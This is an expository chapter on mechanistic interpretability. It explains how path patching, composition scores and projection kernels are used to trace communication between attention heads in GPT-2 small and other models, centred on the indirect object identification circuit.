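One could test a claim about function fairly directly by retraining the model from the same starting weights while blocking the gradient from the reader back to the writer. The reader would still use the writer's output as usual. If much the same writer forms, training didn't need this reader to produce it. If the writer never forms, that is good evidence that training built it partly because the reader used its output. The test takes little compute for a two-layer model but is hardly feasible for a large one. The result could also be ambiguous, because the retrained model might solve the problem in another way, as models do when they build the induction circuit with Q-composition instead of K-composition.

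## What does a patching experiment show when it names sender and receiver heads?

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), by Wang, Variengien and colleagues, is the best-known attempt to follow a chain of exchanges through a language model trained on ordinary text. They studied GPT-2 small, the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a toolkit for finding and testing circuits, still calls the task they chose the most replicated in the literature on circuit discovery. Wang and colleagues also introduced path patching, and with it the practice of calling one head the sender and another the receiver.

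### A relay of heads

The earlier example of inhibition and mover heads comes from a task called indirect object identification, or IOI. After "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right name is "Mary", the one that occurs only once. Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and scored the model by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the repeated one. GPT-2 small's average logit difference is 3.56, and it gives the right name the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

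They proposed a circuit of 26 heads. The table lists its main classes, using the example sentence. Head 9.6 is head 6 of layer 9, counting from zero. The last column gives the logit difference that remained when the researchers removed the whole class from the circuit by replacing its outputs with averages.

| Class | Heads | What the class does, according to Wang and colleagues | Score without it |
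|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | At the token after the first "John", writes that "John" came before | 1.31 |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 3.0, 0.10 | At the second "John", attends to the first and writes where it was | 0.60 |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9, 5.8, 5.9 | At the second "John", attends to the token after the first and writes a pointer to the first | 0.97 |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, attends to the second "John" and alters the name movers' queries | 0.24 |
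| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attends to "Mary" and copies it to the output | 2.11 |

The intact circuit scores 3.10 according to the main text, but the appendix that lists these removals implies 2.62. The circuit also contains two heads that make the right name less likely and eight backup heads. The backup heads take over when someone removes the name movers, which is why the last score is so high.

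Wang and colleagues describe these heads as "communicating by using pointers". The name movers avoid "John" largely because earlier heads pass on the position where it first appeared. The induction heads' role is surprising because they normally copy whatever followed an earlier token. Wang and colleagues didn't investigate how these heads' output comes to work as a pointer.

A model can solve the task without any such relay. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* reports on tiny transformers trained from scratch on a symbolic version of the task, with six names and a rigid six-token format. A single layer with two heads reached perfect accuracy. One head adds to the logits of both names, and the other mostly adds to the right name and subtracts from the wrong one, so the right name ends up with the higher logit. Neither head can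 receive the other's output, so neither is a sender to the other. A model with two layers of one head each did use composition. Removing the first head's output from the second head's queries cut accuracy by about 100%, removing it from the values cut accuracy by 93%, and removing it from the keys cut accuracy by 27%.

These toy models show that nobody can infer the heads' roles from the task. Only an experiment on GPT-2 small can establish that some of its heads pass on the position of a repeated name. The toy models were never given an English sentence, so they don't show that Wang and colleagues were wrong about GPT-2 small.

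### Path patching, step by step

Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output for every later component at once. If the answer changes, the change may have travelled by any route. Path patching narrows this down. The researcher chooses a writer and a reader, where the reader can be the query, key or value input of a head, or the final residual stream. The researcher also needs two inputs. For the sentence about Mary and John, Wang and colleagues used the same template with three unrelated names, as in "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". No name repeats, so there is no right answer for the heads to find. The method then takes four runs of the model:

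1. Run the model on the three-name sentence and save the activations.
2. Run it on the original sentence and save the activations.
3. Run the original again with the writer's output from the three-name sentence. Hold every other head at its value from run 2, but recompute the MLP layers and the normalisation. Record what the reader would now take in.
4. Run the original once more, changing nothing except the reader's input, which gets the value recorded in run 3. Let everything after the reader respond normally, and measure the logit difference.

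Wang and colleagues averaged the result for each link over more than 200 pairs of sentences. They worked backwards from the output. Three heads stood out as raising the right name's score when the receiver was the final residual stream, and the team called them name movers. The four S-Inhibition heads stood out when the receiver was the name movers' queries. The team then used the S-Inhibition heads' values as the receiver and found the duplicate-token and induction heads.

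Run 4 measures the answer, although the link under test ends at the reader, so the figure for a link combines how much the writer changes the reader with how much the reader affects the answer. A writer could greatly change a reader and still score zero if that reader doesn't affect the answer. For the S-Inhibition heads, Wang and colleagues also examined the readers themselves. When they patched all four heads' paths to the name movers' queries at once, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

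The main description of path patching refers only to a head $h$ and a set of components $R$. The words "sender" and "receiver" appear in an appendix, which lists the procedure's inputs as "the sender attention head" $h$ and the set $R$ of "receiver" nodes. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, use the same words when they credit the method to Wang and colleagues. The appendix of *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) explains the four runs again and includes the instruction to select some components and "call this the sender set".

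In a patching experiment, the "sender" is the head the experimenter chooses to test before running anything, and it keeps that label even if it turns out to have no effect on the receiver. The architecture already fixes the direction of any effect, since a head in layer 7 can't read from layer 9, so the experiment adds only the size of the effect. A paper that refers to "the sender head" may mean the head the experimenter chose or a head the experiment showed to affect the receiver, and only the second is a claim about the model.

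### Direct, but through what?

Suppose a writer adds 2 to the residual stream on the original input and 0 on the other input. A later MLP layer adds the writer's output minus 1, or 0 if that is negative. Another head adds 3 minus the writer's output. The reader receives the sum of all three outputs.

| What the researcher does | Writer | MLP | Other head | Reader takes in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
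| Replaces the writer's output and recomputes everything | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Path patching: also holds the other head still | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Holds the MLP still as well | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The writer's total effect on the reader is the change from 4 to 3. Its direct effect, which path patching measures, is the change from 4 to 1. The total is smaller because the other head makes up for most of the loss.

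The two methods can also differ in their effect on the answer. Suppose the score for the right answer is the reader's input plus twice the writer's output, so it starts at 8. Ordinary patching lowers it to 3. Path patching lowers it only to 5, because in the last run the writer's output is back at 2 for every component except the reader. Both figures are correct, but ordinary patching measures the writer's total effect on the score, while path patching isolates the part that passes through the reader.

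A less obvious problem is that a third of the "direct" effect in the bottom row of the table went through the MLP layer, which path patching in its original form recomputes but doesn't name. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) explains that Wang and colleagues treated MLP layers as part of the path between heads because they took IOI to consist of moving information between tokens, which only heads can do. Two MLP layers lie between S-Inhibition head 7.3 and name mover 9.9, and seven lie between duplicate-token head 0.1 and head 7.3.

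The MLP layers matter to the task. Wang and colleagues found that removing any single one after the first had little effect, but removing all of these together lowered the logit difference to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. "Directly" in these results therefore means "without passing through another head". Such influence doesn't require a connection in the sense defined earlier, because an MLP layer could carry it.

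The distinction between direct and total effects comes from causal mediation analysis, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues show that their general form of path patching computes what Judea Pearl calls a path-specific effect. They applied it to the induction pair in a two-layer model without MLP layers. On the textbook account, the induction head's queries and values depend only on the tokens at their own positions, and its keys depend only on the previous-token head. The researchers fed a different text to every other path into the induction heads and measured how much the model's loss changed on each example. On a scale where 0% is the hypothesis that the induction heads don't matter and 100% means an identical loss on every example, the textbook paths scored 28.2%. When the researchers also let the other first-layer heads pass on the relevant tokens, the score rose to 48.6%. This measure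 is strict, since errors in opposite directions don't cancel. Even so, the clearest known case of one head passing information to another seems to involve a good deal of information that the textbook account omits.

### What the S-Inhibition heads pass on

Swapping in a sentence with three unrelated names removes three pieces of information at once: that a name repeats, which name it is, and where it first appeared. If patching in a head's output from that sentence makes the answer worse, any of these could have been the message. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that, in general, this kind of experiment finds which parts matter but "does not consider what computations they perform".

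Wang and colleagues therefore built narrower contrasts. They took the outputs of all four S-Inhibition heads from a donor sentence, inserted them into the run on the original sentence, and recomputed everything that followed. The donors below illustrate their six conditions for an original sentence that names Mary first and John second, then has John give the drink.

| Donor sentence | Repeated name | Where it first stands | Logit difference |
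|---|---|---|---|
| When Mary and John…, John gave | John | Second place | 3.55 |
| When Alice and Tom…, Tom gave | Unrelated | Second place | 2.45 |
| When John and Mary…, Mary gave | Mary | Second place | 1.77 |
| When John and Mary…, John gave | John | First place | −0.99 |
| When Tom and Alice…, Tom gave | Unrelated | First place | −1.96 |
| When Mary and John…, Mary gave | Mary | First place | −3.16 |

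The fourth row is the most striking. The donor's repeated name is still John, but it first stands where Mary stands in the original, and the model now leans towards "John". With both name and place reversed, as in the last row, the model prefers the wrong name almost as strongly as it used to prefer the right one. Wang and colleagues concluded that the heads write two signals, a token signal (which name to avoid) and a position signal (which place to avoid), and that their effects roughly add:

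$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,S_{\text{pos}} + 0.99\,S_{\text{tok}}$$

Here $S_{\text{pos}}$ is 1 for the original place and −1 for the other. $S_{\text{tok}}$ is 1 for the original name, 0 for an unrelated one and −1 for the other name in the sentence. The average error is 7% of the baseline. All six measured values are above the formula's, by 0.14 to 0.45, so something else probably favours the correct name a little.

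They then traced the position signal to earlier heads. Patching the duplicate-token and induction heads from sentences where the name's position had changed produced at least 88% of the drop from patching the S-Inhibition heads. Changing the name but keeping its position produced less than 8%. So the earlier heads supply the position, and the S-Inhibition heads presumably pick up the name itself at the second "John", which they attend to. The position appears to be relative, because the logit difference hardly changed (3.56 before and 3.57 after) when the source sentences had longer openings but the same distance between the two occurrences of the name. Beyond that, Wang and colleagues said they had no complete answer about what the signals are.

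This is much better evidence for a message than showing only that a head matters. The experimenters changed one property at a time, and the answer changed as it should if later components were using that property. But their test treated the four heads as a block and let their outputs reach every later component, so it doesn't show which component used the property. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, treats finding which heads carry each signal as a search problem, with every subset of the four as a candidate.

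*Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) examines one receiver, the queries of name mover 10.0. The S-Inhibition heads contributed to those queries through features for the repeated name and its position, and not significantly through features for the correct name, which agrees with the original account. But the other two name movers, one layer earlier, also contributed to those queries, through features for the correct name. Head 10.0 therefore receives information from the other two name movers, whereas the original account places all three in parallel at the end of the circuit.

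The signal is wrong in the patched runs because the experimenter made it wrong, but it may also be wrong without patching. Wang and colleagues tried unpatched prompts that repeat both names, with an extra sentence about Mary between the trip to the store and John's gift. The model preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so adding a sentence doesn't by itself explain the errors. With the extra sentence about Mary, the S-Inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary". They seem to have sometimes written a misleading signal that the name movers then used, which would be misrepresentation in roughly Harding's sense. The researchers said they didn't fully understand these cases, and they didn't complete the argument by correcting the heads' output on the failed sentences and checking that the mistakes went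 away. As with the induction pair, the patching experiments don't test the claim about the heads' function.

### Testing the circuit as a whole

A series of real links might still leave out much of how the model does the task. One of three tests Wang and colleagues set for a circuit is faithfulness, which means it performs about as well as the whole model when averages replace everything outside it. The whole model's logit difference was 3.56, and their circuit came within 0.46 of that, keeping 87% of it.

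Completeness is harder to pass. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits and needs only one of them. Either would be faithful by itself, but a researcher who removed it from the model would find the task still getting done. Wang and colleagues therefore required the circuit $C$ and the model $M$ to go on behaving alike after the removal of any set $K$ of the circuit's heads. With $F$ for the average logit difference, the quantity

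$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

should stay small. It did for random sets and for whole classes of heads. But when the researchers added heads to $K$ one at a time so as to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, which is 87% of the model's entire score. These sets mixed heads from several classes, and it isn't clear what they reveal as missing.

The minimality test checks whether each head in the circuit contributes something once certain other heads are removed. Every head did, though some contributed as little as 1% of the original logit difference.

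Wang and colleagues also tested a smaller circuit, which left out the backup heads, the heads that make the right name less likely, and the less clear-cut duplicate-token and induction heads. With half as many heads, it scored within 0.1 of the whole model, closer than the full circuit did. But it was also easier to show that the smaller circuit was incomplete. A good faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a researcher has found all the senders and receivers, or that every head in the circuit belongs there.

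### A different contrast, a different circuit

Miller and colleagues reran the faithfulness test with other reasonable settings. Wang and colleagues had specified their circuit as a set of links but tested it by removing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues instead removed links at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median score was well over 100%, meaning the circuit outperformed the full model. Scores fell when they replaced activations with those from a single three-name sentence instead of an average, and fell again when they ablated at every token position. Some combinations gave scores below zero. Averaging each prompt's percentage also gives a substantially higher figure than taking the percentage of the averages. They compared seven published circuit studies and found no two that used the same settings.

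Miller and colleagues suggest that small changes in method could have led Wang and colleagues to a different circuit. If so, the label "sender" may describe the procedure more than the model.

One reply is that all causal explanation depends on a contrast. A light is on now, when it was off a minute ago, because somebody pressed the switch, but it is on here and not in the house next door because only this house has electricity. Neither explanation is an artefact, and the two are compatible. Likewise, a name is still the expected next word in the three-name sentences, so using them can show what makes GPT-2 small predict "Mary" *rather than "John"*, but not what makes it predict a name at all. Miller and colleagues recommend setting activations to zero if one wants to include that.

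Their best example supports this reply. They examined a tiny transformer compiled from a program rather than trained, so its true workings are known. The model computes what share of the characters so far are "x", and one of its links carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Swapping in that link's activation from another input therefore changes nothing, and the link is left out of the circuit. Setting the activation to zero removes position information that the model needs, so under that test the link is included. Three discovery algorithms had seemed to fail on this model because they used swaps while the answer key was based on zeros. When the answer key was also based on swaps, all three recovered the circuit perfectly. The link is an odd case for communicative labels too, because the reader needs what the writer supplies, but the supplied signal never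 varies and so carries no information about the input.

The reply doesn't cover changes of method that leave the question the same. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that a standard discovery algorithm found substantially different circuits when the only change was the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. A faster algorithm also found substantially different circuits when only the names in the IOI sentences changed. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) measures how stable circuits are when researchers repeatedly draw new samples from the same data. Across models and tasks, the overlap averaged 0.56, where overlap is the number of links two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either.

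Redundancy probably explains part of this. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, point out that if two components do the same job, removing either has a small effect but removing both has a large one, so a component's importance depends on the other components. An algorithm that removes heads one by one would discard whichever it reached first and keep the other.

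Later work has made some of the instability look less serious. Miller and colleagues had found single prompts on which the IOI circuit's score ran to tens of thousands of percent. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that such extreme values mostly come from the metric. The score is a ratio, and it becomes unreliable when the model's own preference is weak, because the denominator is then small. They also present a discovery method whose circuits change less, or at least no more, when they resample the data. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that an effect that is significant under one kind of ablation and not under another doesn't by itself show that the two disagree. The same study compares circuits for subject-verb agreement found under five input conditions. The links that appeared in at least three conditions recovered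 practically all of the circuits' accuracy, while the links common to all five recovered much less.

But Wu and colleagues also found that differently worded templates activate different circuits for what a person would call the same task, including IOI. On subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits hardly overlapped. An average over 15 templates could hide such a division.

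None of this contradicts a claim about a single link, provided the claim states its contrast. For example, on these sentences, giving the name movers' queries what head 8.6 writes for three unrelated names lowers the preference for the right name. This is a fact about GPT-2 small, and the donor sentences show fairly well what the S-Inhibition heads pass on as a group. There is much weaker evidence that these 26 heads, and no others, are the senders and receivers for IOI. Researchers nevertheless use the list as an answer key. *CircuitKIT* runs six discovery algorithms on the task and reports how closely the heads they rank highest match the classes that Wang and colleagues named. Miller and colleagues warn against reading too much into such comparisons, because a poor match may mean that an algorithm missed the senders, or only that it used a different ablation from the one used to produce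 the list.

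## Can the weights alone show which components communicate?

A patching result holds for the sentences the researchers tested. A trained model's weights are the same for every sentence, so it would be convenient to identify which components communicate from the weights alone. Elhage and colleagues proposed a score for this in 2021. Researchers have since disagreed about whether it works on models larger than toy models, and the answer seems to depend on which attention heads they examine and what they compare the score with.

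### The composition score

Let $W$ be the matrix through which a writer adds to the residual stream, and $R$ the matrix through which a later component reads from it. The composition score is

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

The double bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The product $RW$ is the direct link from writer to reader, and the division stops a pair from scoring high just because its weights are large. When both components are attention heads, $W$ is the writer's OV matrix. $R$ is the reader's QK matrix for K-composition, its transpose for Q-composition, and the reader's OV matrix for V-composition.

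Neurons are the simplest case, because each reads from one direction and writes in one direction. Suppose one neuron writes along (1, 0) and a later one reads along (0.8, 0.6). Both vectors have length 1, so the score is their dot product, 0.8, which is also the cosine of the angle between them. If the first neuron's activation is 5, it adds (5, 0) to the stream, which contributes 0.8 × 5 = 4 to the second neuron's input.

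The score is still 0.8 if the first neuron is inactive on every text the model is ever given, and so never passes anything to the second. It is also 0.8 if a third component adds (1, −8) whenever the first neuron is active. The stream then holds (6, −8), and the second neuron takes in 4.8 − 4.8 = 0. A score of exactly zero is more informative, because it means that the reader takes in nothing directly from that writer on any input.

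A head in GPT-2 small writes in 64 directions and reads from 64, with different strengths. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* includes a formula for what the score does with them:

$$C^2 = \sum_{k,\ell} p_k\, q_\ell \cos^2\theta_{k\ell}$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of the reader's squared weight that lies on its $k$-th direction, $q_\ell$ is the corresponding share for the writer's $\ell$-th direction, and $\theta_{k\ell}$ is the angle between these directions. So $C^2$ is an average of how well the directions line up, with stronger directions counting for more.

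This makes raw scores hard to interpret. Suppose one head writes to 64 directions and another reads from the same 64, all with equal strength. Then $C^2$ is 64 × (1/64)², or 1/64, and $C$ is 0.125. Two neurons with that score would be nearly perpendicular, but it is the highest score possible for two heads that spread their weight evenly over 64 directions.

### Splitting a head into single directions

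*Talking Heads* applied the score to GPT-2 small, where patching experiments on the IOI task had already shown which heads affect which. The known pairs, such as duplicate-token head 3.0 and S-Inhibition head 7.9, did not reliably score higher than pairs with a random head, although the researchers had expected them to.

They suspected that each message occupied only a few of a head's directions, and that the other directions were drowning it out. So they split each head's matrix with a singular value decomposition, which rewrites any matrix as a sum of simple terms:

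$$W = \sum_i s_i\, u_i v_i^T$$

Each term picks up whatever lies along one direction, $v_i$, and writes it along another, $u_i$, scaled by the singular value $s_i$. A head in GPT-2 small has 64 such terms. The researchers number them from zero, strongest first, so 8.6.2 is the third-strongest term of head 8.6.

Now the known pairs stood out. The score between 8.6.2 and the queries of name mover 9.9 was five standard deviations above the average for the terms of head 8.6. Each of the other S-Inhibition heads had one dominant term. Duplicate-token head 3.0 had two, 3.0.1 and 3.0.2, which overlapped strongly with what the S-Inhibition heads take into their values. On long strings of random tokens, these two directions separated repeated tokens from new ones quite well.

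The researchers found no such term for K-composition, which they tested on previous-token head 4.11 and induction head 5.5. This is a bit awkward, because introductions to the subject usually use this pair as their example. The likely explanation is that the previous-token head has more information to pass on. One number is enough to indicate which of two names a name mover should avoid, but identifying which of some 50,000 tokens came before presumably takes many directions.

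To test whether the dominant terms had an effect, the researchers edited them out of the weights. They measured this with an inhibition score, the name mover's attention to the correct name minus its attention to the first occurrence of the repeated name. Removing the dominant term from a single S-Inhibition head usually lowered the score by 7 to 14%, but removing it from head 7.3 made little difference.

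They also tried the reverse, keeping only one term of every S-Inhibition head. When they kept the term that overlapped most with the name mover, the average inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3. When they kept each head's strongest term instead, it fell to 0.04. So a head's strongest term can be nearly useless to a particular receiving head, even when a much weaker term carries a good part of the message.

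The researchers then replaced the whole output of head 8.10 with a vector along the direction of term 8.10.1 and varied its length and sign. With one sign, the name mover avoided whichever name came first, and with the other it avoided whichever came second, regardless of which was the right answer. Random heads and other terms had no comparable effect. This agrees with the position signal that the patching experiments had found, but here one direction of one head was enough to switch the name mover's attention.

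Such interventions can mislead, because pushing activity along a direction may open a route that the model doesn't ordinarily use. The researchers therefore also swapped the values along these directions between pairs of sentences that differed as little as possible. On average the model lost 97.5% of its preference for the right name, but it switched to the other name in only 35% of cases. In earlier work they cite, the corresponding figures were −8% and 0% for a baseline, and 111.5% and 45.1% for a direction optimised for this effect. The direction found from the weights was therefore not far behind the optimised one.

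### A small channel with limited room

The same study gives an example of how a model could use such a channel outside the IOI task. The model reads a shopping list, then reads it again in a different order with one item missing, and has to name the missing item. GPT-2 small gets worse at this as the list grows.

Scaling one direction could move the name mover's attention only to the first or last item. When the researchers varied three directions together, one for each of three S-Inhibition heads, they could steer the attention to any item on a short list. Each item had its own wedge of this three-dimensional space. With nine or ten items, the wedges became small and started to break up, which the researchers think partly explains why the model fails on long lists.

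They set the three values according to where the right answer stood in the list, which raised accuracy from 64% to 86% for three items. For eight items, accuracy rose to about 51%, roughly the unaltered model's accuracy with four. The gain shows that the name mover can use a better position signal than the one it normally gets. It doesn't show that the model had already computed the right position and failed to pass it on, because the experimenters had to know the answer to set the values.

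### A strong overlap with a weak effect

The researchers also searched for other heads that overlapped strongly with the queries of name mover 9.9. The term 8.3.0 had the highest score of all. It is the strongest term of a head that no earlier account of the IOI task had mentioned. Removing 8.3.0 changed the inhibition score by less than 0.01.

Head 8.3 might do something else. In "I see the pork. I am eating", it attends from "eating" back to "pork", but much less if the verb is "drinking". Its average attention to a noun was about 35% when the noun suited the verb and about 5% when it didn't. The researchers guessed that the head passes the name mover information about which words would make sensible continuations. But when they added a large multiple of head 8.3's direction to the stream, the name mover's attention to the relevant word rose only from 9% to 12% on average, and the effect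 was inconsistent across texts.

So the researchers could barely detect any influence on this name mover from the head that overlaps with it most strongly. They may have tested it on the wrong texts, and nobody can rule that out from the weights. All such searches have this problem, because whenever a high score comes with a null result, the right input may not have been found yet.

### Every pair in the model

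*The Communication Map of a Transformer* applies the composition score, under the name "coupling coefficient", to every possible pair of writer and reader in a model, without starting from known circuits. It covers seven models: three sizes of GPT-2, GPT-Neo-125M and three sizes of Pythia, a series of open models released with training checkpoints. The writers and readers include single neurons and the matrices that turn tokens into vectors and vectors into logits. GPT-2 small has about 630 million eligible pairs. Pythia-6.9B has about 130 billion, which a single consumer graphics card can score in 11 minutes.

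Interpreting so many scores requires knowing what chance would produce. If the reader's directions were randomly oriented relative to the writer's, $C^2$ would average exactly $1/d$ whatever the strengths of the directions, where $d$ is the width of the stream. In GPT-2 small, $d$ is 768, which corresponds to a $C$ of about 0.036.

Between 70% and 89% of head pairs, depending on the model, were more than two standard deviations from this level. In a randomly initialised model only 4 to 5% were, about what chance would produce, so the departures come from training. For K-composition in GPT-2 small, 55% of pairs overlapped more than chance and 34% overlapped less. For V-composition the figures were 25% and 65%. The study calls pairs that overlap less than chance "avoidant". It is still unclear why they are so common in V-composition.

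A pair of heads can score "far from chance" even when its overlap is only slightly above the chance level. The study works through one pair, head 4.7 writing and head 8.10 reading, which scores 15.7 standard deviations above chance. Two heads with no overlap would score 36 standard deviations below. These figures imply that the pair's $C^2$ is about 1.44 times the chance level, and that a pair only 6% above chance would already be two standard deviations out. The test is this sensitive because random overlaps between two sets of 64 directions average out to almost the same value each time.

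If nearly half of all head pairs overlap more than chance, that standard can't pick out which ones communicate. The study uses a stricter one to draw the map. It compares each pair with other trained pairs of the same kind at the same distance in layers, and keeps those whose overlap is unusually high even in that group. In GPT-2 small this leaves 1,051 of 28,512 candidate links between heads (9,504 pairs, with one candidate each for queries, keys and values). The statistical procedure keeps the expected share of false discoveries (links whose overlap is ordinary for their kind) below 5%, but it doesn't estimate how many of the links go unused.

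The procedure ranked previous-token head 4.11 as the top K-composition writer into all five of the model's known induction heads, although it had no information about induction. *Talking Heads* examined one induction head and found no single term of head 4.11 that stood out for it. Both results make sense if the trace of the preceding token is spread over many directions, because it would then be visible in the whole matrix but not in any single term.

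### What the ablation of a community tests

A clustering algorithm used the 1,051 links to group the heads into five communities. One community of 30 heads contained all five induction heads and two of the three IOI name movers. An ablation of this community fixed what each head gathers from other positions at its average value.

The test text was a block of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A model that can copy from context predicts the second block much better than the first, so the difference in loss measures how well it copies. Ablating the community removed 94.7% of this difference, compared with a median of 1.9% for random sets with the same number of heads in each layer. The five induction heads alone accounted for 60.8%, so looking only for heads with the textbook attention pattern would have missed some that matter.

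Smaller ablations give a less tidy picture:

| Heads ablated in GPT-2 small | Copying destroyed | Matched random sets, median | Matched random sets, highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five induction heads | 60.8% | 0.5% | 1.4% |
| Previous-token head 4.11 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
| The other 24 heads | 13.5% | 5.6% | 36.1% |
| All but the induction heads | 72.9% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| The whole community | 94.7% | 1.9% | 4.9% |

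Head 4.11 is the top-ranked writer into the keys of every induction head, yet the model copies almost as well without it. Removing the other 24 heads did no more damage than removing one of their random control sets, but removing all 25 together destroyed 72.9% of the model's copying. The paper attributes this to redundancy, which is plausible, but it means that a link's rank on the map is a poor guide to the effect of removing the writer.

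This experiment is also limited as evidence for a *communication* map, because it removes heads without testing any particular link between them. If 30 heads all helped with copying but never read anything from one another, ablating them would destroy copying just as thoroughly. The result shows that overlaps in the weights can sort heads into groups that matter for the same ability, but heads may also overlap because they work with the same kind of information. The experiment didn't include ablating the other four communities, so we don't know what they do, or how much copying would survive without any one of them.

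The ablation result replicated better in some models than in others. In GPT-2 medium, ablating the community removed 93.4% of copying, while ablating the controls removed 2%. In GPT-Neo-125M, ablating random sets of heads matched by layer removed 97.1%, and the author treats that model as a caveat, not as evidence. In Pythia-2.8B, the community contained 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, so any set matched by layer had to include many of the same heads, and ablating such a set removed 90.5%. Ablating an equal number of heads from outside the community removed only 2.9%.

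A further experiment ranked all the neurons in GPT-2 small by how much their output overlapped with what the induction heads read. Ablating the top 100 removed less than 1% of copying, but ablating the top 1,000 removed 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for matched random neurons. The neurons' output also reached every other component, so they may have affected copying by other routes than the induction heads. Still, ranking neurons by their overlap with those heads predicted which ones would matter for copying.

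The study also removed directions from the stream instead of components from the model. Of the ten directions that heads and the embedding matrices share most, it deleted the two most closely tied to token position before every layer. This destroyed between 82% and 96% of copying in six models, while deleting two random directions destroyed at most 3%. The damage was fairly specific in GPT-2 small, where the loss on ordinary text rose by 1.6 nats (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural). In the Pythia models it rose by 8 to 10 nats. Guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a total loss of about 10.8, so the Pythia models can't have kept much of their ability to predict text. The Pythia result also depends on activations as well as weights, because those models have no matrix of position embeddings and the study had to estimate one from activations.

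### Should strong directions count for more?

Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, think the composition score is a poor measure, partly because it gives more weight to strong directions. They propose to discard the strengths and ask only how far the space in which one head writes overlaps the space from which another reads. If $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_m$ are the angles between the two spaces, taken from the best-matched pair of directions to the worst, their measure is

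$$\mathrm{PK} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \cos^2\theta_i$$

It ranges from 0 to $m$, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. When the two spaces share some directions exactly and are otherwise perpendicular, it equals the number of shared directions.

A small example shows how much the two measures can differ. In it, a stream has four dimensions, and a writer writes along the first with strength 3 and along the second with strength 1.

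| Reader | What it reads | Composition score | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | First dimension (strength 3), third (strength 1) | 0.90 | 1 |
| B | First dimension (strength 1), second (strength 3) | 0.42 | 2 |
| Chance level | | 0.50 | 1 |

A is well connected to the writer by the composition score but exactly at chance by the projection kernel. B is slightly below chance by the composition score but has a perfect overlap by the projection kernel. Both calculations are correct. A has the higher composition score because it reads most strongly where the writer writes most strongly, and B's overlap is perfect because it reads from every direction in which the writer writes.

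The two measures mostly agree across the 9,504 head pairs of GPT-2 small, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Some drop was inevitable, because selecting pairs that score high on at least one measure weakens the correlation. But researchers look for communicating heads among the top-ranked pairs, where the choice of measure matters a lot.

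Yamagiwa and colleagues then tested which measure was better at finding heads with a known role. They ranked all the pairs by each measure and scored how early in the ranking the 36 heads they had labelled with a class from the IOI study appeared. On a scale where 1 is perfect and a random order would give about 0.25, the projection kernel averaged 0.395 and the composition score 0.265. The projection kernel also scored higher, on average, in two other small models, BLOOM-560M and Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct.

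A result of 0.265 is hardly better than random, which fits what *Talking Heads* reported about unsplit matrices. The composition score did best on links into keys (0.352) and no better than random on links into queries and values. This is also what we would expect if messages to keys use many directions and messages to queries and values use only a few.

This test is lenient on both measures, though, because a top-ranked pair counts if it contains labelled heads, whether or not those two heads are known to affect each other. For values, only one of the projection kernel's top 20 pairs linked two labelled heads, even though patching had traced the position signal from the duplicate-token and induction heads into the values of the S-Inhibition heads. If those messages occupy one or two of 64 directions, a measure that counts all 64 equally would probably miss them.

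### Why the two papers disagree about the raw score

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* recovers the induction wiring with a score that Yamagiwa and colleagues found nearly useless for identifying IOI heads. The two results don't conflict, because the papers differ in at least three ways.

One dispute is whether a direction's strength is signal or distortion. The map's author argues that it is signal. A head may have a key direction that none of its queries match, so information arriving there has no effect on attention. The composition score gives such a direction almost no weight because it uses the whole QK matrix, while the projection kernel uses only the key matrix and counts the direction in full. The opposing argument is that strength in the weights matters only in combination with the activations. The composition score is in effect calculated as if a writer's inputs were equally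 likely to point in any direction, and in real transformers they aren't. The experiment in which the strongest terms of the S-Inhibition heads were nearly useless supports this argument.

The papers also differ in how they prepare the weights. Suppose we halve the second coordinate of everything that components write, and double the second coordinate of everything that they read. Leaving normalisation aside, the model computes the same thing as before. But the reader (0.8, 0.6) from the first example has become (0.8, 1.2), and its score with the writer (1, 0) has dropped from 0.8 to about 0.55. Normalisation layers contain adjustable scales of this kind. The map uses reading weights with those scales merged in, while the main results in the other paper use the weights as they are. Yamagiwa and colleagues report that merging the scales changes composition scores substantially, and they consider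 this a weakness of the score. The projection kernel is also affected, because stretching the stream changes the angles between spaces.

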